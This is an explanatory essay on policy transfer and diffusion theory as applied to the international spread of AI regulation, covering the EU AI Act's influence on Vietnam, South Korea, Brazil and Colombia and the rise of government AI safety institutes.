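# Policy diffusion and policy transfer in the spread of AI regulation

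## What are policy transfer and policy diffusion, and how can copying be told from coincidence?

Policy transfer and policy diffusion are the two main approaches in political science to explaining how governments come to adopt policies that other governments already have. Transfer research usually traces one case of borrowing in detail, from the officials who found the foreign policy to the version they brought home. Diffusion research looks at many governments at once and tests whether adoption by some changes the likelihood that others will adopt the policy. Scholars developed both approaches by studying policies such as pensions, taxes and smoking bans. The regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer case. Parts of the European Union's AI Act have counterparts in other countries' laws and bills. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced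 models. Legislators in more than one place have written compute thresholds, which impose duties once a model's training has used a set number of calculations. These similarities may come from copying, but governments that face the same technology in the same years may also arrive at similar rules independently.

### Two definitions

*Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) defines transfer as a process in which people use knowledge of one political setting, past or present, to develop policies, institutions, administrative arrangements or ideas in another. The standard definition of diffusion comes from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in their *Introduction* to a collection on the worldwide spread of markets and democracy. They write that diffusion occurs when a country's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". A single borrowing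 counts as transfer, but diffusion requires a pattern, because one case can't show that decisions depend systematically on earlier choices elsewhere.

A transfer study reconstructs an episode, mostly from qualitative evidence, while a diffusion study tries to explain adoption across a population of governments over a period of years, mostly with statistics. Gilardi (2012), in *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence*, thinks that the two concepts refer to essentially the same phenomenon, and Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, treat transfer as a special case of diffusion. Wolman (2009), in *Policy Transfer*, also treats transfer as a kind of diffusion, but he defines diffusion more broadly, so that it includes a government responding to a local problem unaware that any other has done the same. That definition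 loses a useful distinction. Simmons and colleagues treat such independent adoption as the null hypothesis, which a researcher has to rule out before calling a pattern diffusion.

### The transfer framework

American political scientists began studying in the 1960s how innovations spread among states and cities. Richard Rose later studied "lesson-drawing", in which officials voluntarily and more or less rationally look for something that works elsewhere. Dolowitz and Marsh reacted to this work in a 1996 article that widened the subject to include governments and international bodies that push a policy on others. *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research?* (Benson and Jordan, 2011) traces the term "policy transfer" to that article. Dolowitz and Marsh's framework is a set of questions to ask about a case. Latin American pension reform, which Kurt Weyland investigated, illustrates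 them well. Chile privatised its pensions in 1981, and several countries in the region later did the same.

Governments commonly look abroad because of dissatisfaction with a policy at home, public disquiet, uncertainty or political competition, or because they want a respectable precedent for something they already intend to do. In other cases they have little choice, because a stronger party forces the policy on them or because their neighbours' policies have changed their own situation.

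The 1996 list of who transfers policy includes elected officials, parties, civil servants, pressure groups, experts and supranational institutions, and the 2000 article adds consultants and non-governmental bodies. In Bolivia, as Gilardi retells Weyland's findings, a crucial link was a budget director who heard the architect of the Chilean reform give a keynote speech. In El Salvador, it was a consultant who had worked on the Chilean reform and had come to help with a smaller project.

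Policy transfer and diffusion can spread a goal, an instrument, an institution or an ideology. They can also spread a negative lesson, which is a decision not to repeat somebody else's mistake. Weyland distinguishes a model, one specific and coherent design such as Chile's pension scheme, from a principle, such as universal health coverage, which leaves the design open. According to *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012), models are more likely to spread without major changes, while principles lead to reforms that vary from country to country.

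Officials looking for a policy tend to look first at their own country's past and then at foreign governments, especially those known for innovation. They sometimes focus on only a few of the available foreign examples. Weyland found far less contact with pension experts from Argentina and Colombia than with those from Chile, although all three countries had reformed their pensions.

Dolowitz and Marsh distinguish four degrees of transfer. Copying is direct and complete. Emulation, in their sense, adopts the ideas behind a programme but not its details. Combination mixes elements from several places. With inspiration, a foreign policy prompts a change at home, but the result does not draw on the original.

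"Emulation" has a different meaning in each of the two literatures. Dolowitz and Marsh use it to describe how much of a policy a government took, while Simmons and colleagues use it to describe adopting a policy because peers or leaders treat it as appropriate, whatever its results. If a country reproduces a prestigious foreign law word for word, Dolowitz and Marsh would call that copying and Simmons and colleagues would call it emulation. Below, the word has Simmons and colleagues' meaning unless otherwise stated.

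A complicated programme is harder to transfer than a simple one, and past decisions, domestic institutions, ideology and a shortage of money or staff all narrow what the borrower can do. Dolowitz and Marsh describe three ways transfer can fail. It is uninformed when the borrowers know too little about how the policy works in the country it came from. It is incomplete when they leave out elements that made the policy succeed there. It is inappropriate when they neglect the economic, social, political and ideological differences between the two countries. J.C. Sharman's work on tax blacklists, which Gilardi also cites, gives an extreme example of careless borrowing. Venezuela's legislation referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature and to the Mexican constitution, and it put Venezuela on its own blacklist because the Mexican list had included Venezuela.

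Because motives are often mixed, the 2000 article arranges transfers along a continuum. It begins with lesson-drawing by perfectly rational officials, followed by lesson-drawing by officials with limited information. Next come governments that act voluntarily but feel they must, for instance to gain international acceptance. Treaty obligations and loan conditions are further along, and direct imposition is at the far end. Some cases are hard to place. EU rules bind member states, but Benson and Jordan point out that the member states must first approve them in the Council.

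### Four mechanisms of diffusion

Dolowitz and Marsh arrange cases by how free the borrower was, while Simmons and colleagues distinguish four ways one government's choice can influence another's: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

In coercion, a powerful government, or an organisation under its influence, wants a policy adopted elsewhere and changes a weaker government's incentives until adoption looks like the better option. The standard tool is attaching conditions to loans. In softer forms, other countries may have to coordinate around a dominant country's rule, or its actions may leave them little choice but to follow, as when Mexico liberalised after the United States and Canada agreed on free trade. To show coercion, a researcher must establish who applied the pressure, that they favoured the policy, and how the pressure reached the adopting government. The evidence is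 mixed. Gilardi reports an estimate that the prospect of EU membership explains about 40 per cent of the variance in regulatory quality among post-communist countries, whereas studies of pension reform found no relationship with World Bank lending.

Competition can spread a policy without anyone applying pressure. One government changes a rule in a way that attracts investment or helps its exporters, and its rivals follow for fear of losing business, even if they preferred the old rule. This happens only if the policy affects trade or capital flows fairly soon, or investors believe it does, and governments can tell who their rivals are. Governments respond to their economic peers, so a coffee exporter is expected to watch other coffee exporters and ignore countries that sell steel. Competition can also raise standards. Manufacturers had to meet California's strict car-emission rules or lose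 that market, and firms that have already paid to comply have reason to want the same rules at home. The Brussels effect, in which firms apply EU rules worldwide and foreign governments then adopt similar laws, also starts with companies and markets.

Learning is a change of belief about what a policy achieves, brought about by evidence from elsewhere. Economists describe it with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new data. Suppose, to invent a case, that a government gives a proposed rule a 40 per cent chance of working. A foreign country already has the rule and reports a success. If the rule works, the probability of such a report is 0.8. If it does not, the probability is still 0.3, because officials like to announce successes and good outcomes have other causes. The revised belief is the probability of a true success divided by the probability of any reported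 success:

0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64

Belief rises from 40 to 64 per cent. A second, independent success would raise it to about 83 per cent. If the first result had been a failure, belief would have fallen from 40 to 16 per cent. If the foreign country has passed the rule but has no results yet, there is no evidence of whether the rule works, and belief stays at 40 per cent. A government might still reason that the foreign one must have known something. Herds form this way. Simmons and colleagues cite economic models in which actors follow a few leaders, suppress their own information and together end up worse off.

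Real officials don't weigh evidence as a good Bayesian would. Many Latin American policymakers judged Chile's reform a success because savings rose dramatically, but the rise later turned out to have mainly other causes. Lee and Strang, in the same collection as Simmons and colleagues, found that rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s took seriously evidence that a smaller public sector helps growth and heavily discounted evidence to the contrary. Sometimes who adopts a policy matters more than the data. Italy's smoking ban, for example, impressed the Swiss because nobody had expected Italians to obey it.

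In emulation, governments adopt a policy regardless of its results. They follow what experts and international organisations define as the work of a modern state, or they follow countries that share their language, religion or history. For example, developing countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights without the means to carry them out, and their welfare spending did not rise. As a norm spreads, the burden of proof shifts from the policy's supporters to its opponents. A policy's name may spread further than its content. Wolman recalls a study of American enterprise zones in which this happened, with the label applied to a wide range of programmes.

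A researcher can derive from each of these chains what to look for in a set of similar laws.

| Mechanism | When governments adopt | Whose version they follow | What reasons they give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | After a demand or a conditional offer, the most dependent countries first | The one that the powerful party prefers | Obligations, conditions, pressure from outside |
| Competition | Soon after a direct rival moves, often before anyone can judge results | That of rivals for the same trade or capital, above all where it affects firms' costs | Investment, jobs, equal terms for exporters |
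| Learning | After results appear; later or never if the results are bad | That of a government with good results, with known faults corrected | Evaluations, figures, experience abroad |
| Emulation | After leaders or many peers have moved, with or without results | That of a prestigious or culturally close country, sometimes in name only | International norms, good practice, standing among peers |

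The last column is the weakest evidence of the three. Governments can blame an international lender for reforms they wanted anyway, or cite a foreign model to justify a decision they made for domestic reasons. When Barack Obama put off a meeting with the Dalai Lama, some governments used it as an excuse to avoid irritating China, according to the Dalai Lama's envoy. Still, talk can be informative when there is a lot of it to analyze. *Policy Diffusion: The Issue-Definition Stage*, a study of smoking restrictions in American states, found that the spread of the policy within a state's network predicted some of the terms people in that state used to discuss it.

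### Why similar laws prove little

In 1889 Francis Galton heard a paper that compared marriage customs across many societies. He objected that some of those societies might have taken their customs from a common source, in which case they shouldn't be counted as separate observations. Social scientists still call this Galton's problem. The reverse mistake is to assume that similar laws must have been copied from a common original. Maggetti and Gilardi give the example of people who open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. They all act at the same time because of the rain, not because they are imitating each other.

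The timing of adoptions does not by itself show whether governments copied one another. Adoptions of a new policy often follow an S-shaped curve, with a few pioneers, then a rush, then a levelling off. The share of democracies in the world rose along such a curve from under 30 per cent in 1980 to almost 60 per cent in 2000, and Simmons and colleagues note that this shape is classically associated with diffusion. But a shared pressure that builds gradually can produce the same curve if some governments give way to it sooner than others. Political economists had explained the opening of national markets this way, as a response to falling transport and communication costs. Geographical clusters do not prove copying either, since neighbours tend to have similar economies and problems.

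The usual remedy is a statistical model that gives both explanations a chance. In a simple form for yes-or-no adoption it reads:

chance that country i adopts in year t = F( a + b·x(i,t) + r·Σ w(i,j)·y(j,t−1) )

Here x stands for the country's own traits, such as its wealth, the party in power or the severity of the problem, and the international pressures on it. The term y(j,t−1) is 1 if another country j had the policy the year before and 0 if not. The weight w(i,j) measures how closely i and j are connected, Σ adds up the weighted adoptions, and F turns the total into a probability. If r is zero, other countries' choices make no difference after controlling for x, and independent adoption remains the explanation. If r is clearly positive, that is evidence of interdependence.

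Gilardi calculates the weighted sum for a policy that varies by degree, the share of lost wages that unemployment benefits replace. In his simplified example, France has three neighbours, with rates of 65.6, 45.2 and 77.2 per cent. Each gets a weight of one third, which gives France a value of 62.7.

The result depends on the weights, because each mechanism implies a different set. For example, a hypothetical country might follow any of three others, A, B and C, of which A and C have adopted the policy. If trade rivalry sets the weights at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.7 and competition predicts strong pressure to follow. If cultural ties set them at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the sum is 0.2 and emulation predicts little. With enough countries and years, researchers can test which set fits the data better. In a study of tax competition among Swiss cantons, Gilardi and Fabio Wasserfallen used commuter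 flows as weights, since people who work in Zurich and live in Aargau could easily move for lower taxes. Weights based on distance would have been misleading for Ticino and Valais, which share a border but are connected only by a mountain road that is closed for most of the year.

Elkins, Guzman and Simmons applied this method to bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors. They found that developing countries were much more likely to sign a treaty when their closest competitors had done so, and somewhat more likely in years when the treaties were associated with higher investment elsewhere. Shared language, region and colonial history made no difference. They concluded that competition was the strongest driver and that learning played some part, but they did not rule out pressure from lenders.

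### Why the mechanisms are hard to separate

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) is one of the more successful attempts. It examined three types of antismoking policy in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence for all four mechanisms: learning from earlier adopters, competition among nearby cities, imitation of larger cities, and coercion by state governments. It also found that imitation, which corresponds to emulation here, was shorter-lived than the others. Larger cities were better at learning from others and less inclined to imitate, according to *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, a summary from the Ford School at Shipan's own university. But few policies offer as much evidence as this study had, with hundreds of cities under one national constitution and 25 years of decisions.

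In other studies, researchers have used the same indicator to measure different mechanisms. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles from 1990 to 2012 and found that similarity of position in a network, such as a trade network, was used 13 times to measure competition, 12 times for emulation and 6 times for learning. Geographical closeness was used 10 times for learning and 11 times for emulation. Even the number of earlier adopters is interpreted in different ways. Some scholars take it as the strength of a norm, while Wolman reports another interpretation, in which governments treat frequent adoption as a sign of success. A positive correlation with such a variable shows that influence occurred, but not which mechanism produced it.

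The mechanisms of diffusion are hard to tell apart partly because they overlap in practice, not only because the indicators are imperfect. An official with little time who follows the country she knows best is learning in a limited sense, but she is also doing what emulation theorists describe. The International Monetary Fund both attaches conditions to its loans and persuades people that its ideas are sound. Common causes are another problem, because a shock the researcher hasn't measured can enter the weighted sum and look like influence. Adding a separate term for each country and each year helps, but Gilardi warns that it doesn't fully solve the problem.

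Studying a single case in detail can provide evidence that regressions lack. Katja Biedenkopf traced the influence of EU environmental law on American states. Legislators in Washington State borrowed only concepts, but many people involved knew the EU legislation well, so she inferred some learning. California's policymakers wanted to lead the United States by following the EU and paid less attention to the details, which looks more like emulation. Shared wording can also be evidence of copying, and researchers now measure this text reuse with software. It can show that drafters used a foreign text, but seldom why.

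### Objections to both literatures

The transfer framework has drawn the harsher criticism. James and Lodge (2003), in *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, argue that it hides the differences between diverse and conflicting theories by grouping them under one heading. They also object that calling a failed policy an "incomplete transfer" redescribes the failure without giving an independent reason for it. This seems right up to a point, since the three labels explain failure only if a researcher can say beforehand which elements a policy needs to work. *Politics, Power and Policy transfer* instead criticises such research for assuming that officials follow a rational process. The continuum partly answers this criticism, since it allows for limited rationality and coercion. Benson and Jordan defend the distinction between voluntary and coercive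 transfer, which has lasted, and note that scholars of Europeanisation and globalisation have used the concept of transfer. But they concede that almost any movement of knowledge could now count as transfer, and that the concept still does not yield clear predictions.

The sharpest dispute in diffusion research is over whether coercion counts as diffusion. Maggetti and Gilardi exclude it because they take diffusion to imply that no central actor coordinates the spread. Simmons and colleagues also call diffusion processes characteristically uncoordinated, but they include coercion. The practical reason to include it is that researchers who leave it out of the comparison may mistake its effects for learning or emulation.

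Marsh and Sharman (2009), in *Policy diffusion and policy transfer*, regard the two literatures as complementary because each is strong where the other is weak. Diffusion scholars look for patterns and emphasize structure, while transfer scholars trace processes and emphasize the people involved. Marsh and Sharman argue that both literatures have paid too little attention to developing countries and that neither has criteria for judging whether a policy succeeded. The lack of criteria is a serious problem for demonstrating learning, because a valid measure of learning has to include how well the policy did elsewhere. Maggetti and Gilardi argue that most studies attempt too much, and they advise measuring one mechanism properly rather than several badly.

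## Is the EU AI Act being copied abroad, and is that the Brussels effect?

Commentators who expect the EU AI Act to spread usually name one mechanism, the Brussels effect. The Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, including subliminal manipulation and social scoring of citizens. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which serve listed sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit. Before putting such a system on the market, a company must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Chatbots must disclose that they are not human, and most other systems face few new duties.

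### Company practice and foreign law

The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the theory of the Brussels effect to explain why companies often follow EU rules even where laxer ones apply. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists her five conditions for the effect. The EU market must be big enough that firms want to be in it, and the EU must be able to design and enforce its rules. The rules must be strict enough that a firm that meets them will probably meet other countries' rules too. The target must be inelastic, meaning that regulation doesn't drive away much demand. Finally, the product must be non-divisible, meaning that making a separate European version is impossible or not worth the money. For AI, a separate version can mean changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two sets of technology.

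If the conditions hold, firms apply EU rules worldwide, which is the de facto effect. Because they have already paid to comply, they may lobby other governments to adopt the same rules. Foreign law then moves towards EU law, which is the de jure effect.

Almada notes that people now use "Brussels effect" for any influence the EU has on foreign lawmaking. This broad use obscures an important difference between what firms do and what governments do. A firm can apply EU rules to everything it sells even if no government copies the Act, and a government can copy the Act without market pressure because its officials think the law is good or because the EU has prestige. Bradford's five conditions explain only the firm's behaviour.

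The de jure route overlaps with diffusion, since in both a government's decision depends on an earlier decision elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes four channels by which the Act could enter foreign law. Officials may use it as a blueprint because they expect it to be good and to fit their own goals, which is learning or emulation. The EU may promote it in international bodies. The EU may also reward or demand adoption, for instance through trade rules, which comes close to coercion. Only the fourth channel depends on companies. Once they comply with EU rules, a government can adopt similar ones without adding much to their burden.

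The Act also applies directly to foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. *EU AI Act*, an article in Privacy Laws & Business, distinguishes this extraterritorial application from foreign legislatures emulating the Act. An American firm that complies with the Act for its European customers is obeying a law that binds it, so its compliance is not policy transfer.

### What companies outside the EU have done

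Siegmann and Anderljung made their predictions in August 2022, when the Act was still a proposal. High-risk products made up an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU market for AI. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for only some of these products, including medical devices, certain legal technology and some systems for managing workers. They thought the effect was less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. They also expected some copying by governments, especially those that trade heavily with the EU, and thought China was more likely to copy than the United States.

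The best evidence on companies so far comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which collected data on 2,973 of them. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47 per cent of the firms citing the Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation calls this a Brussels effect that is visible but "not yet broad-based". These firms number about 96, or 3 per cent of the sample, because only 13 per cent of the companies have a formal framework for governing AI and only 53 per cent of those mention the Act.

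Citing the Act also doesn't show that a firm applies it in other markets. Hajdari writes that the non-EU firms have no legal obligation to follow it, but also that it covers any organisation whose AI systems are used in the bloc. Many of the North American firms in the group have a significant EU business, so they are probably preparing to obey a law that binds them. To demonstrate a de facto effect, a researcher would have to find EU-standard risk management or record-keeping in products that the same firms sell outside the EU. Under earlier EU digital rules, some companies redesigned only their European services or made Europe-only versions, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* Many firms also have few such practices to extend to other markets. Thomson Reuters' *AI governance gap* reports that 72 per cent of the companies in the dataset conduct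 no AI impact assessments.

General-purpose models are a more promising case for the Brussels effect. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice to keep their access to the European market. Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested that developers of such models might want every product built on them to meet EU requirements by default. A model that a company trains once and sells everywhere is hard to divide, so Bradford's last condition may well hold here.

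### How much four governments took

In a study for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Anda Bologa found few governments following the EU. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Peru had two AI laws that echoed the EU's, but analysts doubted its ability to supervise them. Britain, Japan, Singapore and several others had chosen lighter rules. Bologa blames the Act's complexity, its up-front costs and the fact that the EU legislated before international talks had settled much. The study is out of date, though. It omits the law Vietnam passed in December 2025 and treats Canada's bill as still pending, whereas AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation* (2026) lists it as dead. Any such count also depends on what qualifies as a copy, and judging that requires looking at the laws' provisions.

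Vietnam has taken the most from the EU AI Act. Its draft law had four risk tiers, from banned uses down to low-risk ones, duties for powerful general-purpose models, and fines based on revenue. Digital Watch's *Vietnam unveils draft AI law inspired by EU model* describes the draft as modelled partly on the EU's approach. The final law has three tiers and puts the bans in separate provisions. This is a smaller change than it appears, because the EU Act also puts its bans in a separate article, and the "four tiers" are a popular summary of the Act.

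According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *A Closer Look at Vietnam’s New AI Law* (2026), Vietnam requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before use and again after any significant modification. An outside body must certify the result for some of these systems. Providers must also manage risks, control their data, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight, much as in the EU. Vietnam departs from the EU model by including harm to national interests and national security in its definition of high risk, and by having the prime minister decide which systems are on the high-risk list. It also requires providers of medium-risk systems to notify a ministry before deployment, which the EU does not require for systems that have only transparency duties.

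In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms this is combination, with a large part taken from EU procedures. The law took effect on 1 March 2026, although it leaves many details to implementing rules. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's First Standalone AI Law* calls it a "clear manifestation of the Brussels effect", citing its risk classification and EU-like concepts. Those similarities are evidence that the drafters used the EU text, but not of market pressure. The draft appeared less than three months after a broader law on the digital technology industry, whose AI framework it was meant to replace, and a government moving that fast might simply have wanted a ready-made template.

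**South Korea** took much less. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, has a "high-impact" category that resembles the EU's high-risk one. According to CEPA, developers of high-impact systems must file a risk review with the science ministry and may seek outside certification, but they don't need an independent audit or a thick technical file. The law therefore lacks the inspection before launch that gives the category force in Europe. It also has no counterpart to the EU's outright bans, and its maximum fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), compared with €35 million or 7 per cent of global turnover in the EU. Almada notes that people sometimes describe the Korean law as influenced by the EU, but doesn't say whether they are right. If the category did come from the EU, this is emulation in Dolowitz and Marsh's sense, which means adopting the idea without the details. Korea began enforcing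 the law in early 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *International AI Regulation Tracker* (2026).

**Brazil's** Bill 2338 dates from 2023, before the EU adopted its Act, so the drafters could borrow only from the EU's proposal. The bill sorts systems into excessive, high and lower risk. Almada describes the framework as inspired by the EU's, with more emphasis on fundamental rights. The EU has limited powers to legislate on such rights and built much of the Act out of product-safety law. Brazil's Congress is not bound by those limits and can address rights directly. This too is emulation in Dolowitz and Marsh's sense. The Senate approved the bill in late 2024, after industry objections had weakened some of the high-risk provisions, and it was still advancing through Congress in May 2026.

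Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto (2026), in *The Rise of AI Authorities?*, expect AI laws in Latin America to develop like the region's recent data protection reforms, in which legislators adopted a broad statute along European lines and budgets and local institutions then reshaped it. The main choice is whether to give oversight of AI to the existing data protection authority or to a new agency.

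**Colombia's** Bill 025 of 2026 copies Bill 043, which was itself modelled on the EU AI Act. Ministers filed Bill 043 in July 2025, merging more than thirteen initiatives. El Cronista's *Cambian las escuelas* traces its risk approach to the EU Act, and the provisions described in Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* support this. The bill would have banned subliminal manipulation and social scoring, and it would have allowed live facial recognition in public only when a judge authorised it in urgent cases, such as a search for a missing person. It would have classed AI used in recruitment, state subsidies and criminal investigations as high-risk. It would also have created a new authority led by the science ministry, test zones for companies and public bodies, and rules on civil and criminal liability. Bill 043 lapsed on 19 June 2026, when the deadline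 for passing it expired before any vote.

According to a lawyer quoted in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026), Bill 025 repeats most of the lapsed Bill 043 and adds some principles on local knowledge and free competition. Its nearest source is therefore Colombian. A text-reuse program might well find EU wording in Bill 025, but that wording would have come through Bill 043. In October 2026 Bill 025 was still pending in the House, and another lawyer told Semana that he did not expect the new government to support it as it stood.

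### Would the EU's rules suit Colombia?

Opponents of the Colombian bills are in effect objecting to inappropriate transfer, meaning borrowing that ignores differences between two countries. Viloria Núñez (2026) argues in *Regulación inteligente* that copying is not a solution for a country with less regulatory capacity, an economy of small firms and an urgent need to raise productivity. The technology industry's association asked Congress to drop Bill 043 on similar grounds. Lozano (2026) reports in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* that the association argued that 91.8 per cent of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and only 2.4 per cent of those use AI. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues more generally that rules modelled on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, have already imposed high costs on innovation in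 poorer countries.

The association's figures support its case only in part. If so few small firms use AI, few would have anything to comply with today, and the bill had only light rules for ordinary tools such as translators and customer-service chatbots. Much of its high-risk list concerned uses of AI by the state. The figures are more relevant to firms that might adopt AI later and could be deterred by the paperwork.

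The better argument against copying the Act is about capacity. Strict duties need a competent authority to check that companies and ministries fulfil them, and Colombia would have to build one from nothing, with an advisory council of unpaid experts. Almada makes the same point about many countries. But this criticism is still a forecast, because no Colombian version of the Act has been in force. Bill 043 expired because of a deadline, which is not evidence of how its rules would have worked. James and Lodge complain that labels for failed transfer only redescribe the failure, and critics could meet that complaint by making their forecast precise. They would be right if a Colombian law passed and either the authority could not review the assessments it received or small firms gave up useful systems because of compliance costs.

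### Is the market behind it?

In Colombia the industry association asked Congress to shelve the bill, and in Brazil industry got the bill's high-risk provisions weakened. If Bradford's market mechanism were producing these laws, companies would be lobbying for EU-style rules. Switzerland, Britain and Japan all trade heavily with the EU but declined to copy the Act, contrary to what Siegmann and Anderljung expected of close trading partners, although the Swiss do want their rules to be compatible with it. Norway is writing the Act into its own law because, as a member of the European Economic Area, it has a treaty duty to adopt single-market rules.

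Almada predicted in March 2025 that the Act would be influential, though less so than the GDPR. He pointed to China's separate path, American hostility and the lighter approach of Korea and Japan. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence?* (2025) likewise finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media. But nine months after Almada suggested that a shortage of expertise might stop countries from replicating the high-risk rules, Vietnam enacted a version of them. His point may still hold for enforcement, since requiring conformity assessments is much easier than carrying them out.

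He also notes that the Act's definition of an AI system drew on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. A legislature whose definition matches the EU's may therefore have taken it from the OECD without looking at the Act.

### Copying before the results are in

None of the four governments could have seen how the EU's high-risk rules work, because those rules do not yet apply. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone them to 2027 and 2028. Brazil's Senate and South Korea had acted by the end of 2024. Vietnam's law took effect in March 2026, so Vietnam began applying its version of the high-risk rules before the EU did.

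This makes it impossible to learn from the results of the Act's central provisions. In the Bayesian example above, a foreign law without results left the government's belief at 40 per cent. Officials could still learn from other things, such as criticism of the EU's text or years of experience with the GDPR. The postponement is also evidence, since it suggests that the rules were harder to put into practice than the EU had thought. But Semana's account of Bill 025 mentions no change made in response to the postponement.

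Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, proposes a different account of how such laws spread, based on the theory of experimentalist governance, in which no jurisdiction sets the rules for the others. Governments facing deep uncertainty each try their own instruments, watch one another's results and copy selectively. His best evidence is that the risks of AI are far less well defined than those of earlier digital technology, and that the Act is mostly procedural and leaves much undecided. The uneven borrowing in Vietnam and Korea fits this account, as does the EU's revision of its own law.

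Almost any partial copy of the Act would fit experimentalism, so the fit is weak evidence for the theory. Experimentalism also requires governments to monitor results, and there have been hardly any so far. Emulation is the simpler explanation when a legislature copies a prestigious text before anyone has tried it. The theory can be tested properly after 2028, by checking whether later adopters drop the provisions that worked badly in Europe and keep those that worked well.

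### Pressure for and against

The accounts of these four cases report no EU demand or trade condition. The EU has worked through international bodies instead. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Almada thinks the EU arguably used the negotiations to influence other countries. The treaty can also serve as a substitute for the Act. Switzerland plans to implement the treaty through small changes to existing laws, which lets it show commitment to the same values without adopting the Act's rules.

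American pressure works against the spread of EU-style rules, and the clearest example concerns competition law. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?* describes how South Korea's government refused to move forward with a bill on online platforms because it feared damaging trade relations with the United States. American officials have also threatened retaliation against European and Japanese regulators who crack down on American companies. Such coercion can stop a policy from spreading, but a count of adopted laws would miss it. The same threats could deter a government from passing an EU-style AI law. They did not stop South Korea from putting its AI Basic Act into force, but the act's fines are at most €21,000, so American companies had little reason to object.

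## Why did so many governments set up AI safety institutes?

AI safety institutes spread faster than any part of the EU AI Act, although no treaty obliged governments to create them. Britain announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute there. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that ten jurisdictions had launched such institutes by February 2025.

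### From two institutes to a network

Japan opened an institute in February 2024. In the following months the EU launched its AI Office, Canada promised C$50 million for an institute, and Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). In it, they commended work to create or expand such bodies and declared an ambition to link them in a network.

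The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. A fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, were not listed, and Kenya joined without having signed. The membership was the same in mid-2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

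Several members joined the network without an institute. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a think-tank paper written shortly before the first meeting, reports that Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had institutes, and that the EU had a safety unit inside its AI Office. Canada and South Korea had announced plans for institutes. France had a joint evaluation programme run by two research bodies but had not yet named it as its institute. Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would create one. By September 2026, both were on the list of established institutes in Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026).

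Counts of countries with AI safety institutes should therefore be treated with caution. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that ten other countries have set up organisations like Britain's, often with British help. They cite the announcement of the Seoul agreement for this number, but Italy, Germany and Australia signed that agreement and had no institute at the time.

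### One name for different kinds of work

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together. All three were technical government bodies that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Their main work was safety evaluation, such as testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also did research, worked on standards and cooperated with other governments and with industry.

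Even these three did different work. Only Britain had published significant work on actual evaluations by October 2024. Japan had announced that its institute would do no research and development and planned to use evaluations made elsewhere. The differences are larger when the EU and China are included.

| Body | Main work | Staff or money | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | Testing models before release, safety research, evaluation software | About £50 million a year, over 100 staff | None; companies choose to give access |
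| US AI Safety Institute, since renamed twice | Testing for national-security risks, voluntary standards | $10 million for 2024/25, about a dozen staff in 2024 | None; voluntary agreements |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Surveys, evaluation methods, standards | Unclear in 2024 | None |
| EU AI Office | Enforcing the AI Act, codes of practice, evaluating general-purpose models | €46.5 million to set up, about 50 staff expected in the safety unit | Enforces the AI Act |
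| China AI Safety and Development Association | Representing China abroad, advising the government | No staff or budget of its own visible in 2025 | None reported |

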